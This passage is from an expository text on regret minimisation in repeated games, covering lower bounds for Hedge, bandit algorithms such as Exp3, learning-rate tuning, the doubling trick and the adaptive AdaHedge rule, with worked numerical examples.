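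They pair this with a second game, in which the opponent has only one action and one of the player's two actions is always better. There the player's regret comes from the slow start and is about (ln 2)/η. Lowering η reduces regret in the first game but raises it in the second. The product of the two regrets is about (T ln 2)/8 for any small η, so in a long game at least one of them is at least roughly 0.29√T.

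### No algorithm does better against arbitrary losses

No algorithm can avoid regret of order √(T ln d) if the losses can be arbitrary. For example, if a separate fair coin flip determines each entry of every loss vector, past losses contain no information about the next round, so every algorithm has an expected total loss of T/2.

Each fixed action also loses T/2 on average, but regret compares the player with whichever action turned out luckiest. An action's total loss has a standard deviation of √T/2. When d is large, the lowest of d independent totals typically lies about √(2 ln d) standard deviations below the mean, at

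T/2 − √(T ln d/2).

The expected regret of any algorithm is therefore about √(T ln d/2). Since this is an average over coin flips, at least one sequence of losses must cause that much regret.

In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) made this argument precise for a forecaster who predicts rain each day after hearing d experts. They proved that no algorithm can improve even the constant in √(T ln d/2) when d and T are both large. This holds even if the forecaster knows in advance what every expert will say each day, as long as the weather is unpredictable.

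With few actions, there is some room to improve on Hedge's guarantee. For d = 10, if coin flips set the losses, the lowest of the ten total losses is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. This forces a regret of about 0.77√T on any algorithm, compared with Hedge's guarantee of 1.07√T. For two actions whose losses are always opposite, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues recover Cover's 1965 result that the smallest regret any algorithm can guarantee is about √(T/(2π)), or 0.40√T, compared with 0.59√T for Hedge. They also describe an exactly optimal strategy for their forecasting problem, but their method for computing it takes time exponential in the number of experts.

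Regret per round can be even higher in very short games. In an example from Blum and Mansour, a random half of the actions lose nothing in the first round, a random half of those lose nothing in the second, and so on, while all other actions lose 1. Any algorithm loses at least 1/2 per round on average, but some action has lost nothing as long as T is below log₂ d. With 1,000 actions, a player's regret may therefore average at least 1/2 per round over the first nine rounds.

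### Why the limit does not bind when everyone learns

In a repeated game, a player's losses depend on the other players' choices, and Hedge limits how much a player's strategy can change between rounds. In one round, it changes the ratio between any two weights by at most a factor of e^η, which moves at most η/4 of the total probability. So in a two-player game, if one player uses Hedge, no entry in the other's loss vector can change by more than η/4 from one round to the next. At η = 0.04, the change is at most 0.01, whereas a loss set by a coin flip can go from 0 to 1.

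The next loss vector therefore resembles the last one, and a player who anticipates this can have far less regret than the worst case, as Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. Plain Hedge does not use such a prediction, and its regret can still be of order √T. Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, studied two players who both run plain Hedge on two actions, starting from probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. For every learning rate and every sufficiently large T, there is a game in which at least one player has regret of order √T at some point between rounds T and T + √T. Knowing roughly how long the game will last does not help. Faster convergence requires a different rule, such as an optimistic variant of Hedge.

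### How few rounds can suffice in a game

If each player's regret stayed below a constant c however long they played, c/ε rounds would be enough to reach an error of ε, instead of a number proportional to 1/ε². With c = 5, an error of 0.01 would take 500 rounds. Researchers have looked for limits on such improvements by restricting either what the players know about the game or how much they can compute.

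#### Players who do not know the game

Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, assumes that the players start with no information about their losses and use no randomness in computing their mixed strategies. Hedge and its optimistic variants satisfy the second condition. For every such pair of rules there is a two-player zero-sum game with d actions each in which the larger of the two regrets is at least

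min{T, log₂ d}/48.

The original constant is 1/24, for payoffs between −1 and 1. The bound holds even if each player also sees the other's strategies and losses, and it does not depend on any unproved assumption about computation.

In the proof, Tsuchiya builds the game while the two rules play it. After each round's strategies are fixed, he adds a term to the payoff matrix that raises a lower bound on the sum of the two regrets by a constant. The term would not have changed anything the players saw in earlier rounds, so deterministic rules play the finished game exactly as they played during the construction. The construction must leave one action per player untouched, and each round rules out about half of the remaining candidates for that action, so it runs for only about log₂ d rounds.

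Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least log₂ d/(48ε) rounds in the worst case, provided T is at least log₂ d. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 7 rounds, compared with 11,513 under Hedge's bound. The constant 1/48 is small, but the lower bound's growth with d and 1/ε cannot be improved, because Optimistic Hedge matches it in zero-sum games.

Only the larger of the two players' regrets has such a limit. If one player always mixes evenly over all actions, the other can find the best response after a single round and have almost no regret from then on.

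#### Players who choose single actions

In some zero-sum games, the record of sampled actions needs at least on the order of ln d/ε² rounds to be an ε-CCE, whichever learning rules produced it. If the record of a zero-sum game is an ε-CCE, the players' overall frequencies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) restates a known result that in some zero-sum games every ε-Nash equilibrium uses at least on the order of ln d/ε² actions. A record of T rounds contains at most T different actions per player, so T must be at least of that order. Sampled Hedge already achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

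#### Players with limited computing time

In another line of work, the players know the whole game and can coordinate before it starts, and only their computing time is limited. A distribution is T-sparse if, like σ̄, it is the average of T joint strategies in which the players draw their actions independently. A 1-sparse CCE is a Nash equilibrium, so players who could always reach negligible regret in one round would be solving a problem believed to be intractable.

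Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds*, extended this reasoning to many rounds. Their main result concerns extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence and may not see everything that has happened. If each player's computation per round is polynomial in the size M of the game tree, then some three-player games require at least

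2^((log₂ M)^(1/2 − o(1)))

rounds to bring the error below a certain constant. Here o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as M grows. The result assumes the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that the hardest problems in the class containing Nash equilibrium take truly exponential time.

The proof repeats a game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find many times inside one large game. If the players' joint behaviour is a mixture of only T independent strategies, a player can watch the first few repetitions, work out which of the T is in use and exploit it in the rest. About ln T/ε² repetitions are enough for this. Players gain from this deviation unless the mixture contains a near-Nash equilibrium of the original game, so finding a mixture that prevents such gains must be hard too. A third player is needed to stop the others from using threats about later repetitions to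 sustain unrelated behaviour.

Peng and Rubinstein nearly closed the gap between this limit and what algorithms achieve. Their paper, *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, raises the exponent from 1/2 − o(1) to 1 − o(1), where M is now the number of points at which players make decisions. An exponent of exactly 1 would make the limit M, and known algorithms need a number of rounds proportional to M ln d for a constant error. The result again applies to three players with polynomial-time rules. It requires a weaker assumption than the earlier result, namely that some problems in PPAD cannot be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is the input size raised to a power of its logarithm.

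This slowdown comes from the combination of hidden information and sequential moves, not from hidden information alone. In a Bayesian game, players learn a private type, such as their value for an item at auction, and then all move once. Peng and Rubinstein note that a player can run a separate copy of Hedge for each type, and each copy keeps its usual guarantee, so the number of rounds does not depend on the number of types. They prove a similar result for correlated equilibria, although there the number of rounds grows much faster as ε shrinks.

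For ordinary games given by a table of losses, the computational limits are much weaker. Hedge can run on an extensive-form game by treating each complete plan of play as one action, and this can be simulated efficiently. Anagnostides and colleagues use this to show that, in games with d actions, Hedge and Optimistic Hedge need at least 2^((log₂ log₂ d)^(1/2 − o(1))) rounds to reach a constant error, at any learning rate. This bound grows more slowly than ln d, the number of rounds known to suffice. As of late 2024, no one had ruled out that some polynomial-time rule could find even a 2-sparse CCE.

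Two stronger demands do bring stronger limits:

- **High total payoff.** Suppose the players want a CCE whose total payoff is also close to the best possible. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization* shows that finding one that is d^(1−c)-sparse is NP-hard for every constant c > 0, when the permitted errors shrink as a certain power of 1/d. Efficient rules then need about d rounds even in two-player games, unless P = NP. This is close to the number in which players could simply try out every row or column of the table.
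- **Correlated equilibrium.** Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games*, give evidence that sparse correlated equilibria are hard to compute, by ruling out a broad family of algorithms based on semidefinite programming. Their argument relies on deviations that depend on the recommended action, and it does not seem to extend to CCEs. For extensive-form games, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, prove that it is PPAD-hard to find a correlated equilibrium that uses at most quadratically many joint plans, even with two players.

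None of the computational limits apply to two-player zero-sum games, where the players can compute a Nash equilibrium efficiently and have no regret from the first round. Tsuchiya's limit still applies, because it concerns players who must discover the game by playing it.

### Seeing only the loss of the action played

A commuter usually knows only how long the chosen route took. A player with this kind of feedback, called bandit feedback, must sometimes try actions that look bad, in case they have improved.

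The simplest solution is to set aside rounds for exploration. Blum and Mansour divide the T rounds into K blocks. Within each block, the player tries every action once, at random times, and otherwise keeps to one mixed strategy. At the end of the block, the player passes the d observed losses to Hedge as if they were a full loss vector. Exploration adds at most dK to the regret. Hedge receives only K vectors, each standing for T/K rounds, so its own regret is of order (T/K)√(K ln d). More blocks increase the exploration term and reduce Hedge's regret. The best K is of order (T/d)^(2/3), and the total regret then grows as T^(2/3). Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds, instead of a hundred times as many.

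Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, restored the √T rate with an algorithm called Exp3, which learns from every round. It uses rewards, defined here as 1 minus the loss. After each round, Exp3 estimates the chosen action's reward as the observed reward divided by the probability of choosing that action, and every other action's reward as 0. An action with a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1 gets an estimate of 8 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.8. Exp3 uses these estimates to update exponential weights like Hedge's, and with a small probability it chooses uniformly at random instead, so that no action goes untested for too long.

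When the number of rounds is known, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most

2√((e − 1) T d ln d) ≈ 2.62√(T d ln d).

The extra factor of √d comes from the size of the estimates. The overreaction term in the total-weight proof depends on the squares of the estimates, weighted by the player's probabilities. An action chosen with probability p has an estimate of up to 1/p when it is chosen, and the square of that estimate has weight p. The action's expected contribution is therefore at most p · p · (1/p)² = 1, however rarely the player chooses it, and d actions contribute at most d. The slow-start term still contains only ln d, so rebalancing the two terms gives a regret of order √(T d ln d).

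With ten actions, this bound guarantees an error of 0.05 after about 63,300 rounds, compared with 461 under full information, and an error of 0.01 after about 1.6 million, compared with 11,513. These figures apply to the joint play averaged over all possible runs. Part of the increase comes from looser constants, but the dependence on d is unavoidable. Auer and colleagues prove that for every algorithm with bandit feedback, some losses cause an expected regret of at least (1/20) · min{√(dT), T}. The number of rounds must therefore grow in proportion to d, whereas with full information it grows only with ln d.

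Because the estimates vary so much, the regret of Exp3 may be as large as T^(3/4) in an unlucky run. For this reason, Auer and colleagues designed a variant, Exp3.P, that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely chosen actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

4√(dT ln(dT/δ)) + 4√((5/3) dT ln d) + 8 ln(dT/δ),

and a slight extension of the result covers games, where the losses respond to earlier play. With ten actions and δ = 0.05, this guarantees an average regret of about 0.08 after a million rounds. The corresponding figure for the expected regret of Exp3 is about 0.013, and for Hedge with full information about 0.001.

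## What the best learning rate depends on

The rate η = √(8 ln d/T) requires the player to know the number of rounds T in advance and to know that every loss lies in [0,1]. A player who also knows an upper bound on L*, the total loss of the best action, can sometimes get a much better guarantee. *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2006) classifies regret bounds by the quantities in them. Zero-order bounds contain T and the maximum size of a single loss. First-order bounds replace T with a sum of losses, such as L*.

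Nobody knows L* until the game is over, so a player who tunes the learning rate by it must choose a loss bound B before the first round and hope L* stays below B. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, write that tuning by T or L* takes "precognition".

### Tuning by the loss of the best action

Freund and Schapire track the total weight, as in the proof in the previous section, but use a different inequality for each round. Let β = exp(−η). As a function of r, β^r lies below the straight line that joins its values at 0 and 1:

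β^r ≤ 1 − (1 − β)r, for r between 0 and 1.

With this inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma, Hedge's total expected loss is at most

(ln(1/β) · L* + ln d)/(1 − β).

The number of rounds does not appear. The best β follows in four steps.

1. For β between 0 and 1, ln(1/β) ≤ (1 − β²)/(2β). Dividing by 1 − β gives ln(1/β)/(1 − β) ≤ 1 + (1 − β)/(2β).
2. Let z = (1 − β)/β, so that 1/(1 − β) = 1 + 1/z. Subtracting L* from the bound on total loss then leaves R(T) ≤ zL*/2 + ln d/z + ln d.
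3. If L* ≤ B, the first term is at most zB/2. The sum zB/2 + ln d/z is smallest at z = √(2 ln d/B), where it equals √(2B ln d).
4. Since β = 1/(1 + z), the player should choose β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln d/B)), or η = ln(1 + √(2 ln d/B)).

With this choice,

R(T) ≤ √(2B ln d) + ln d.

The term zL*/2 is again the regret from overreacting, but it now grows with the losses of the best action instead of with the number of rounds. If the best action rarely loses, a player who moves quickly towards it is rarely worse off for it. When B = 0, the learning rate is infinite, so the player mixes evenly over the actions that have never lost, and regret is at most ln d however long the game lasts.

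With d = 10 and T = 10,000, tuning by the horizon gives η ≈ 0.043 and guarantees a regret of at most about 107. If the player knows that some action will lose no more than 100 in total, they can set B = 100, which gives η ≈ 0.194 and lowers the regret bound to about 24. If all players can do this, the bound on the error of σ̄ falls from 0.0107 to 0.0024.

A small B also reduces the number of rounds needed for a given error. If the best action loses 0.02 per round on average and the players tune their learning rates for this, they can guarantee an error of 0.01 after about 1,340 rounds, compared with 11,513 under the horizon bound. In the long run, the guaranteed error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, unless the best action's average loss also goes to zero.

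Tuning by B gives a better guarantee than tuning by the horizon T only when B is below T/4, ignoring the small ln d term. With that term included, the threshold is about 2,400 for d = 10 and T = 10,000. Setting B = T is always valid when losses lie in [0,1], but the guarantee in the example is then 217, about twice the horizon guarantee.

Freund and Schapire show that no algorithm can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor. They also show that, for each β, Hedge guarantees a loss of at most cL* + a ln d for every number of actions d, with c = ln(1/β)/(1 − β) and a = 1/(1 − β). No algorithm can achieve such a guarantee with both constants smaller.

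### The cost of a wrong horizon

Suppose a player tunes Hedge for T₀ rounds but plays T rounds. Substituting η = √(8 ln d/T₀) into the bound ln d/η + ηT/8 gives

√(T₀ ln d/8) + T√(ln d/(8T₀)).

Correct tuning would have given √(T ln d/2). The ratio of the two is

½(√(T/T₀) + √(T₀/T)).

| Error in the horizon, in either direction | Factor on the regret bound |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.06 |
| 4 times | 1.25 |
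| 10 times | 1.74 |
| 100 times | 5.05 |
| 10,000 times | 50 |

A rough estimate of the horizon is therefore good enough for most purposes. Overestimating and underestimating it by the same ratio weaken the guarantee by the same factor, but the consequences differ. With d = 10 and T₀ = 10,000, a player who plays a million rounds is guaranteed average regret of at most 0.0054, compared with 0.0011 under correct tuning, which is still small. If play stops after 100 rounds, the guarantee is a nearly useless 0.54, compared with 0.11 under correct tuning.

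*Hedging in games* includes a game in which the slow start adds regret in this way. One player faces the loss vector (0.4, 0.6) in every round and starts with probability 0.4 on the better action. With a learning rate tuned for a million rounds, the player needs about 860 rounds to raise that probability to 0.5, and each of those rounds adds at least 0.1 to the regret.

### The cost of a wrong loss bound

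If B is greater than L*, the guarantee √(2B ln d) + ln d still holds but is weaker than necessary. If B is less than L*, that guarantee no longer applies, and the player must use the general bound with the actual L*.

If the player in the example tunes for B = 100 but the best action loses 5,000, the regret bound is about 515, since each unit of L* adds about 0.10 to it at η ≈ 0.194. Tuning for B = 5,000 would have given a bound of 154. The opposite mistake, tuning for 5,000 when L* is 100, gives a bound of about 80 instead of 24.

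The figure of 515 overstates the danger. The horizon bound ln d/η + ηT/8 holds at every learning rate, and at η ≈ 0.194 it limits regret to about 255 over 10,000 rounds. The alternating losses of the overreaction example come close to this limit. If five of the ten actions lose 1 in odd rounds and the other five lose 1 in even rounds, a player with this learning rate has a regret of about 242, compared with about 54 at the horizon-tuned rate.

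An optimistic B is therefore risky. In the example, it may improve the player's guarantee from 107 to 24, but if B is wrong, the guarantee may be as weak as 255.

### Losses outside the assumed range

Suppose that a player tunes for losses in [0,1], but the losses actually range from 0 to M. Hedge with rate η then plays exactly as it would with rate ηM if every loss were divided by M. Applying the horizon bound to the smaller losses and multiplying the result by M gives

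R(T) ≤ ln d/η + ηM²T/8.

At η = √(8 ln d/T), this bound is ½(M + 1/M) times that of a player who knew M and divided the learning rate by it. Underestimating the range by a factor of 10 therefore raises the bound by a factor of 5.05, as does underestimating the horizon by a factor of 100. With M = 100, d = 10 and T = 10,000, the player is guaranteed an average regret of at most 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas a player who knew the range could guarantee 1.07. Overestimating the range by a factor of 10 makes learning too slow and also raises the bound by a factor of 5.05.

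Only the differences between the actions' losses within a round matter, because adding the same amount to every entry of a loss vector changes neither Hedge's probabilities nor the regret. If the entries in round t span a range of Mₜ, the term M²T becomes the sum of Mₜ² over all rounds. One round with a range of 10 adds as much to the bound as 100 rounds with a range of 1.

Freund and Schapire's inequality fails for losses above 1. For example, with β = 1/2 and r = 2, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. A player who knows an upper bound M on the losses can divide them by M first, and the guarantee becomes √(2MB ln d) + M ln d, with B in the original units.

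Unlike the range, B changes if the same constant is added to every loss. At the crossing from the first section, stopping has a loss of 1/6. A driver who always meets someone who goes should clearly stop every time, but after 10,000 rounds stopping has a total loss of 1,667, which makes the problem look hard. De Rooij and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each round's smallest loss from all the losses in that round. The driver's regret stays the same, and the total loss of the best action falls to 0.

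Players in a real game may not know the range of their payoffs. A driver who has never crashed, for example, can only guess how bad a crash would be. Almost all results on fast convergence assume that players know an exact limit on their payoffs, but Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026) note in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* that this limit is hard to know in many applications.

### The order of the losses

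Even a player who knew T, L* and the range exactly could not work out the best learning rate. De Rooij and colleagues ran several versions of Hedge for 1,000 rounds on artificial losses for two actions. Two of their sequences differ only slightly in how they start:

- **Sequence 1:** (1/2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), …
- **Sequence 2:** (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), …

The best action loses 499.5 in the first sequence and 499 in the second. Hedge's regret is as follows, where an infinite learning rate means always choosing the action with the lowest total loss so far:

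| Learning rate | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0745 (tuned for T = 1,000) | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 123 | 75 |
| Infinite | 500 | 0.5 |

In the first sequence, the leading action changes after every round from round 2 on, and whichever action leads always loses the next round. In the second sequence, the second action stays in the lead from the end of round 1, so a player who follows the leader makes no further mistakes.

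The formulas for η therefore minimise an upper bound on regret that holds for every loss sequence with a given T or B. The horizon-tuned rate keeps regret below its guarantee of 18.6 on both sequences, but on the second it does much worse than an infinite rate. To choose the best rate for a particular sequence, the player would need to know the order of the losses as well as their total.

### Why the loss bound is harder to know in a game

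A forecaster who combines the predictions of several weather models can estimate B from the models' past errors. The estimate may be wrong, but the forecasts do not affect the weather.

In a repeated game, player i's loss vectors depend on the other players' strategies, which respond to what player i did earlier. L* therefore depends partly on how every player learns, including player i. Even players who know every entry of the loss table may not know how large L* will be.

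In two-player zero-sum games, L* cannot be small for both players if they learn well. Their expected losses add up to 1 in each round, so their total losses add up to T. Subtracting the regrets gives

L₁* + L₂* = T − R₁(T) − R₂(T).

When both regrets are small compared with T, at least one player's best action must lose nearly T/2 or more. This is well above T/4, and tuning by B is worthwhile only below T/4. The error of σ̄ depends on the player with more regret, so when both players have the same number of actions, tuning by B cannot improve the guarantee for the pair.

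B can be small for every player only if the game has outcomes that are good for everyone and the players find them early. *Learning in Games* (Foster, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which two players each choose one of two bins, and each player's loss is the number of players in their bin. Rescaled to [0,1], the loss is 1 for sharing a bin and 0 for being alone. If the players settle on different bins, neither loses anything from then on.

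If both players start by mixing evenly and update Hedge on expected losses, each faces the loss vector (1/2, 1/2) in every round, so both keep mixing evenly and L* = T/2. If they update on the bins actually chosen, their random choices eventually break the tie, and L* depends on how soon this happens.

Players may also start with different weights on their actions. Freund and Schapire allow Hedge to begin with unequal weights, for example to favour an action the player expects to do well. Suppose player 1 initially chooses the left bin with probability p, player 2 chooses the right bin with the same probability, and both use the same learning rate. The table shows L* for each player after 10,000 rounds with expected losses.

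| Initial probability p | L* with η = 0.02 | L* with η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55 | 6 |
| 0.51 | 163 | 17 |
| 0.501 | 278 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

For the same game and horizon, L* is 29 from one starting point and 5,000 from another whose probabilities differ by 0.001. Neither player can see the other's starting point before play begins.

The learning rate matters as well. For p above 1/2 and small η, L* is approximately

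(1/η) ln(p/(2p − 1)),

so players who learn ten times faster have about a tenth of the loss. This makes tuning by B circular, since players need B to choose η, but L* depends on the η they choose. One player cannot resolve this alone. If player 2 never learns and keeps mixing evenly, both bins cost player 1 half a unit per round, and L* is T/2 at any learning rate.

A wrong B does not always lead to regret. If both players mix evenly throughout, L* is 5,000 but regret is zero, because neither bin is better. Assuming the wrong B does more harm if it leads both players to change their probabilities too fast.

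Suppose both players start with probability 0.4 on the left bin, and each sets B = 0, reasoning that the game has outcomes without losses. This makes the learning rate infinite. After round 1, the left bin has the lower total loss for both players, so both choose it in round 2. Both then switch to the right bin in round 3, back to the left in round 4, and so on. They share a bin in every round after the first, while a player who stayed in either bin throughout would have had only about half the total loss. Each player's average regret therefore approaches 1/2. B = 0 would have been correct if they had chosen different bins at the start.

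*Hedging in games* analyses the same game and proves that, from this starting point, regret grows in proportion to T at every learning rate of 6 or more. At η = 6, the players soon alternate between probabilities of about 0.07 and 0.93 for the left bin. They share a bin about 87% of the time, and their regret grows by about 0.37 per round. At rates below 4, players who start with the same probabilities as each other gradually approach choosing each bin with probability 1/2.

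Misjudging the range can cause the same problem, because a learning rate of 0.6 has the effect of a rate of 6 if the losses are ten times larger than expected. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) recounts a similar result for two drivers who choose between two roads whose costs rise linearly with traffic. A fixed learning rate leads to chaotic play if the equilibrium is asymmetric, both drivers start with the same probabilities and the costs are large enough. The paths their strategies follow from infinitely many starting points can then repeatedly come close together and separate again.

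Foster and colleagues reject one algorithm for limited feedback because it needs to know the loss of the best action, or a bound on it, which they consider inappropriate in a game. They point out that Hedge with a fixed learning rate can do without B if the player accepts a weaker goal. At η = 0.1, for example, the player's total expected loss L satisfies

0.9L ≤ L* + 10 ln d,

whatever L* turns out to be. Foster and colleagues use such guarantees to show that the total cost to all players quickly approaches a level close to the optimum in many games. But the guarantee allows regret to grow in proportion to L*, so it does not ensure that σ̄ approaches a CCE when L* grows in proportion to T.

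## Learning without knowing the horizon or the loss bound

Players can avoid guessing the horizon T or the loss bound B by adjusting their learning rates as they play. The aim is an anytime guarantee, a regret bound that holds simultaneously for all rounds without requiring the player to know T.

A regret bound for a known horizon also holds at earlier rounds, but it is weak there. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that if an algorithm keeps regret after T rounds below some number against every adversary, regret stays below the same number at every earlier round. Otherwise an adversary could push regret above that number and then set all remaining losses to zero, which would keep it there until round T. With ten actions, losses between 0 and 1, and a rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, regret therefore never exceeds 107 during those rounds. This bound is uninformative after 100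 rounds, because regret cannot exceed 100 by then anyway. An anytime guarantee, which holds at every round t and is of order √t, is useful after both 100 and 10,000 rounds.

### Restarting with a doubled guess

The doubling trick turns any algorithm for a known horizon into one that works when the horizon is unknown. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (Luo and Schapire, 2013) traces it to *How to Use Expert Advice*. The player guesses a horizon and, if the game outlasts it, doubles the guess and restarts from equal weights. Phase r lasts 2^(r−1) rounds, so new phases begin at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and Hedge uses the rate √(8 ln d/2^(r−1)) in phase r. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which uses this method to combine macroeconomic forecasts, bounds the regret in phase r by √(2^(r−1) ln d/2), even if the game ends partway through the phase.

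The bound for the whole game follows in four steps.

1. The best action over the whole game loses at least as much as the best actions of the separate phases do together. Total regret is therefore at most the sum of the regrets in the phases.
2. If round T falls in phase m, that sum is at most √(ln d/2) times 1 + √2 + … + (√2)^(m−1), which equals ((√2)^m − 1)/(√2 − 1).
3. Phase m began at round 2^(m−1), which is no later than T, so (√2)^m ≤ √(2T).
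4. Since √2/(√2 − 1) = 2 + √2, the result is

R(T) ≤ (2 + √2) √(T ln d/2) ≈ 3.41 √(T ln d/2).

*Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) gives the same factor for bandit feedback. The factor is somewhat pessimistic because it counts the last phase's full bound from its first round. At the start of a long phase, the player has incurred at most the slow-start half of that phase's bound, so the factor is about 2.91 just after a restart and falls to 2.41 just before the next one. Other growth rates hardly help. By the calculation in the four steps, the best choice is to make each phase about 2.62 times as long as the last, which gives a factor of 3.33.

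A player can double a guess of B in the same way, starting from B = 1 and restarting whenever every action has lost more than B in the current phase. Regret in each phase is at most √(2B ln d) + ln d + 1, where the 1 covers the round in which the guess fails. The square-root terms again add up to about 3.41 times the term for a player who knew L*, but every restart also adds ln d + 1. With d = 10 and L* = 100, there are at most seven phases, and their bounds add up to about 77. The bound was 24 for a player who knew B = 100 in advance and 107 for one who knew only that T = 10,000, so restarting loses more than half of the benefit of knowing B.

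Both versions of the trick still require the range of the losses.

### A learning rate that falls over time

Restarting throws away everything the player has learned. The alternative is to keep all past losses and lower the learning rate a little each round:

ηₜ = 2√(ln d/t).

Up to a constant, this is the learning rate for a horizon of t rounds. Luo and Schapire describe this choice as pretending that each round is the last, and they remark that doing so fails for some other algorithms.

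Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, recall that for any decreasing sequence of learning rates, Hedge satisfies

R(T) ≤ ln d/η_T + (η₁ + … + η_T)/8.

The proof tracks a "soft minimum" of the actions' total losses,

Sᵗ(η) = −(1/η) ln((1/d) Σ_b exp(−η Cᵗ(b))),

where Cᵗ(b) is the loss of action b before round t. It exceeds the smallest total by at most ln d/η, and it falls as η rises.

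1. By Hoeffding's lemma, the player's expected loss in round t is at most Sᵗ⁺¹(ηₜ) − Sᵗ(ηₜ) + ηₜ/8.
2. The next learning rate is no larger, so replacing Sᵗ⁺¹(ηₜ) with Sᵗ⁺¹(ηₜ₊₁) can only raise this bound.
3. When the rounds are added up, each soft minimum then cancels with the one from the round before. What remains is the final soft minimum plus all the terms ηₜ/8.
4. The final soft minimum is at most L* + ln d/η_T. Subtracting L* gives the bound.

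With ηₜ = 2√(ln d/t), each of the two terms is at most ½√(T ln d), since 1/√1 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T. Hence

R(T) ≤ √(T ln d) at every round T.

This is √2 times the bound for a known horizon. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues note in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) that Hedge with rates proportional to 1/√t cannot have a better guarantee.

The player must apply the current rate to the whole loss history. If the player instead multiplied the weights by exp(−ηₜ ℓᵗ(b)) each round, early losses would always count for more than later ones. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* states that regret is then no longer controlled.

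A player who lowers the learning rate over time does not need to know the horizon T, but still needs to know the range of the losses. Misjudging that range weakens the regret guarantee by the same factor as it does with a fixed rate.

### Learning rates set from the losses seen so far

A player whose best action rarely loses can use a higher learning rate, and can tell from the losses so far whether this is the case. One early approach replaced B with the best action's total loss so far. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2006) used the variance of the losses under the player's own probabilities, and limited the rate according to the largest range of losses seen so far.

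AdaHedge, the rule that de Rooij and colleagues analyse, measures overreaction directly. Hoeffding's lemma says that Hedge's expected loss in round t exceeds the increase in the soft minimum by at most ηₜ/8. AdaHedge computes the actual excess,

gₜ = xᵗ · ℓᵗ + (1/ηₜ) ln Σ_b xᵗ(b) exp(−ηₜ ℓᵗ(b)),

which de Rooij and colleagues call the mixability gap. Let Gₜ be the sum of these gaps through round t. The learning rate is then

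ηₜ = ln d/Gₜ₋₁.

This choice keeps the slow-start term ln d/ηₜ equal to the overreaction incurred so far. A player who tunes to a known horizon T balances these two terms only at round T, and only in the worst case.

The units of the losses don't affect the player's probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. In round 1 there are no gaps yet, so the rate is infinite and the player mixes evenly. If the losses are (1, 0), the player's expected loss is 1/2, the soft minimum stays at 0 and g₁ = 1/2. The next rate is therefore 2 ln 2, which puts probability 1/5 on left. If the losses are (100, 0) instead, g₁ is 50 and the next rate is a hundredth as large, so left again has probability 1/5.

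To bound the regret, let Mₜ be the range of the losses in round t and M the largest of these ranges.

1. The proof for falling rates still works with gₜ in place of ηₜ/8. It gives R(T) ≤ ln d/η_T + G_T = G_{T−1} + G_T, which is at most 2G_T.
2. In each round, G² grows by 2gₜGₜ₋₁ + gₜ². Since Gₜ₋₁ = ln d/ηₜ and gₜ ≤ ηₜMₜ²/8, the first part is at most Mₜ² ln d/4. Since gₜ ≤ M, the second part is at most Mgₜ.
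3. Adding up the rounds gives G_T² ≤ (ln d/4) Σₜ Mₜ² + MG_T, and therefore G_T ≤ ½√(ln d · Σₜ Mₜ²) + M.
4. Doubling this gives

R(T) ≤ √(ln d · Σₜ Mₜ²) + 2M.

For losses in [0,1], this is at most √(T ln d) + 2, so AdaHedge matches the falling rate almost exactly without knowing T or the range. It also benefits from a small L*. Freund and Schapire's straight-line inequality gives gₜ ≤ ηₜ(xᵗ · ℓᵗ)/2 for losses in [0,1], and the same steps then lead to

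R(T) ≤ 2√((L* + 2) ln d) + 4 ln d + 2.

The leading term is √2 times that of a player who knew L*. With d = 10 and L* = 100, the bound is about 42, compared with 77 for doubling.

The term 2M is harmless in a finite game, where M cannot exceed the range of the loss table, but it matters when occasional losses are extreme. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) assumes a limit only on the average squared loss. The largest loss may then grow as √(dT), which makes a term like 2M outweigh the rest of the bound. The paper gives adaptive algorithms that avoid this term.

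AdaHedge cannot find the best learning rate for every order of losses, so De Rooij and colleagues also built FlipFlop, which switches between AdaHedge and following the leader. Its regret stays within a constant factor of what the better of the two would guarantee.

### Rules without a learning rate

Regret matching has no parameters to tune. It plays each action b with probability proportional to the positive part of its regret ρ(b), which is the player's total expected loss so far minus the total loss of b. If no regret is positive, the player can choose any action. Multiplying all losses by a positive constant leaves the probabilities unchanged.

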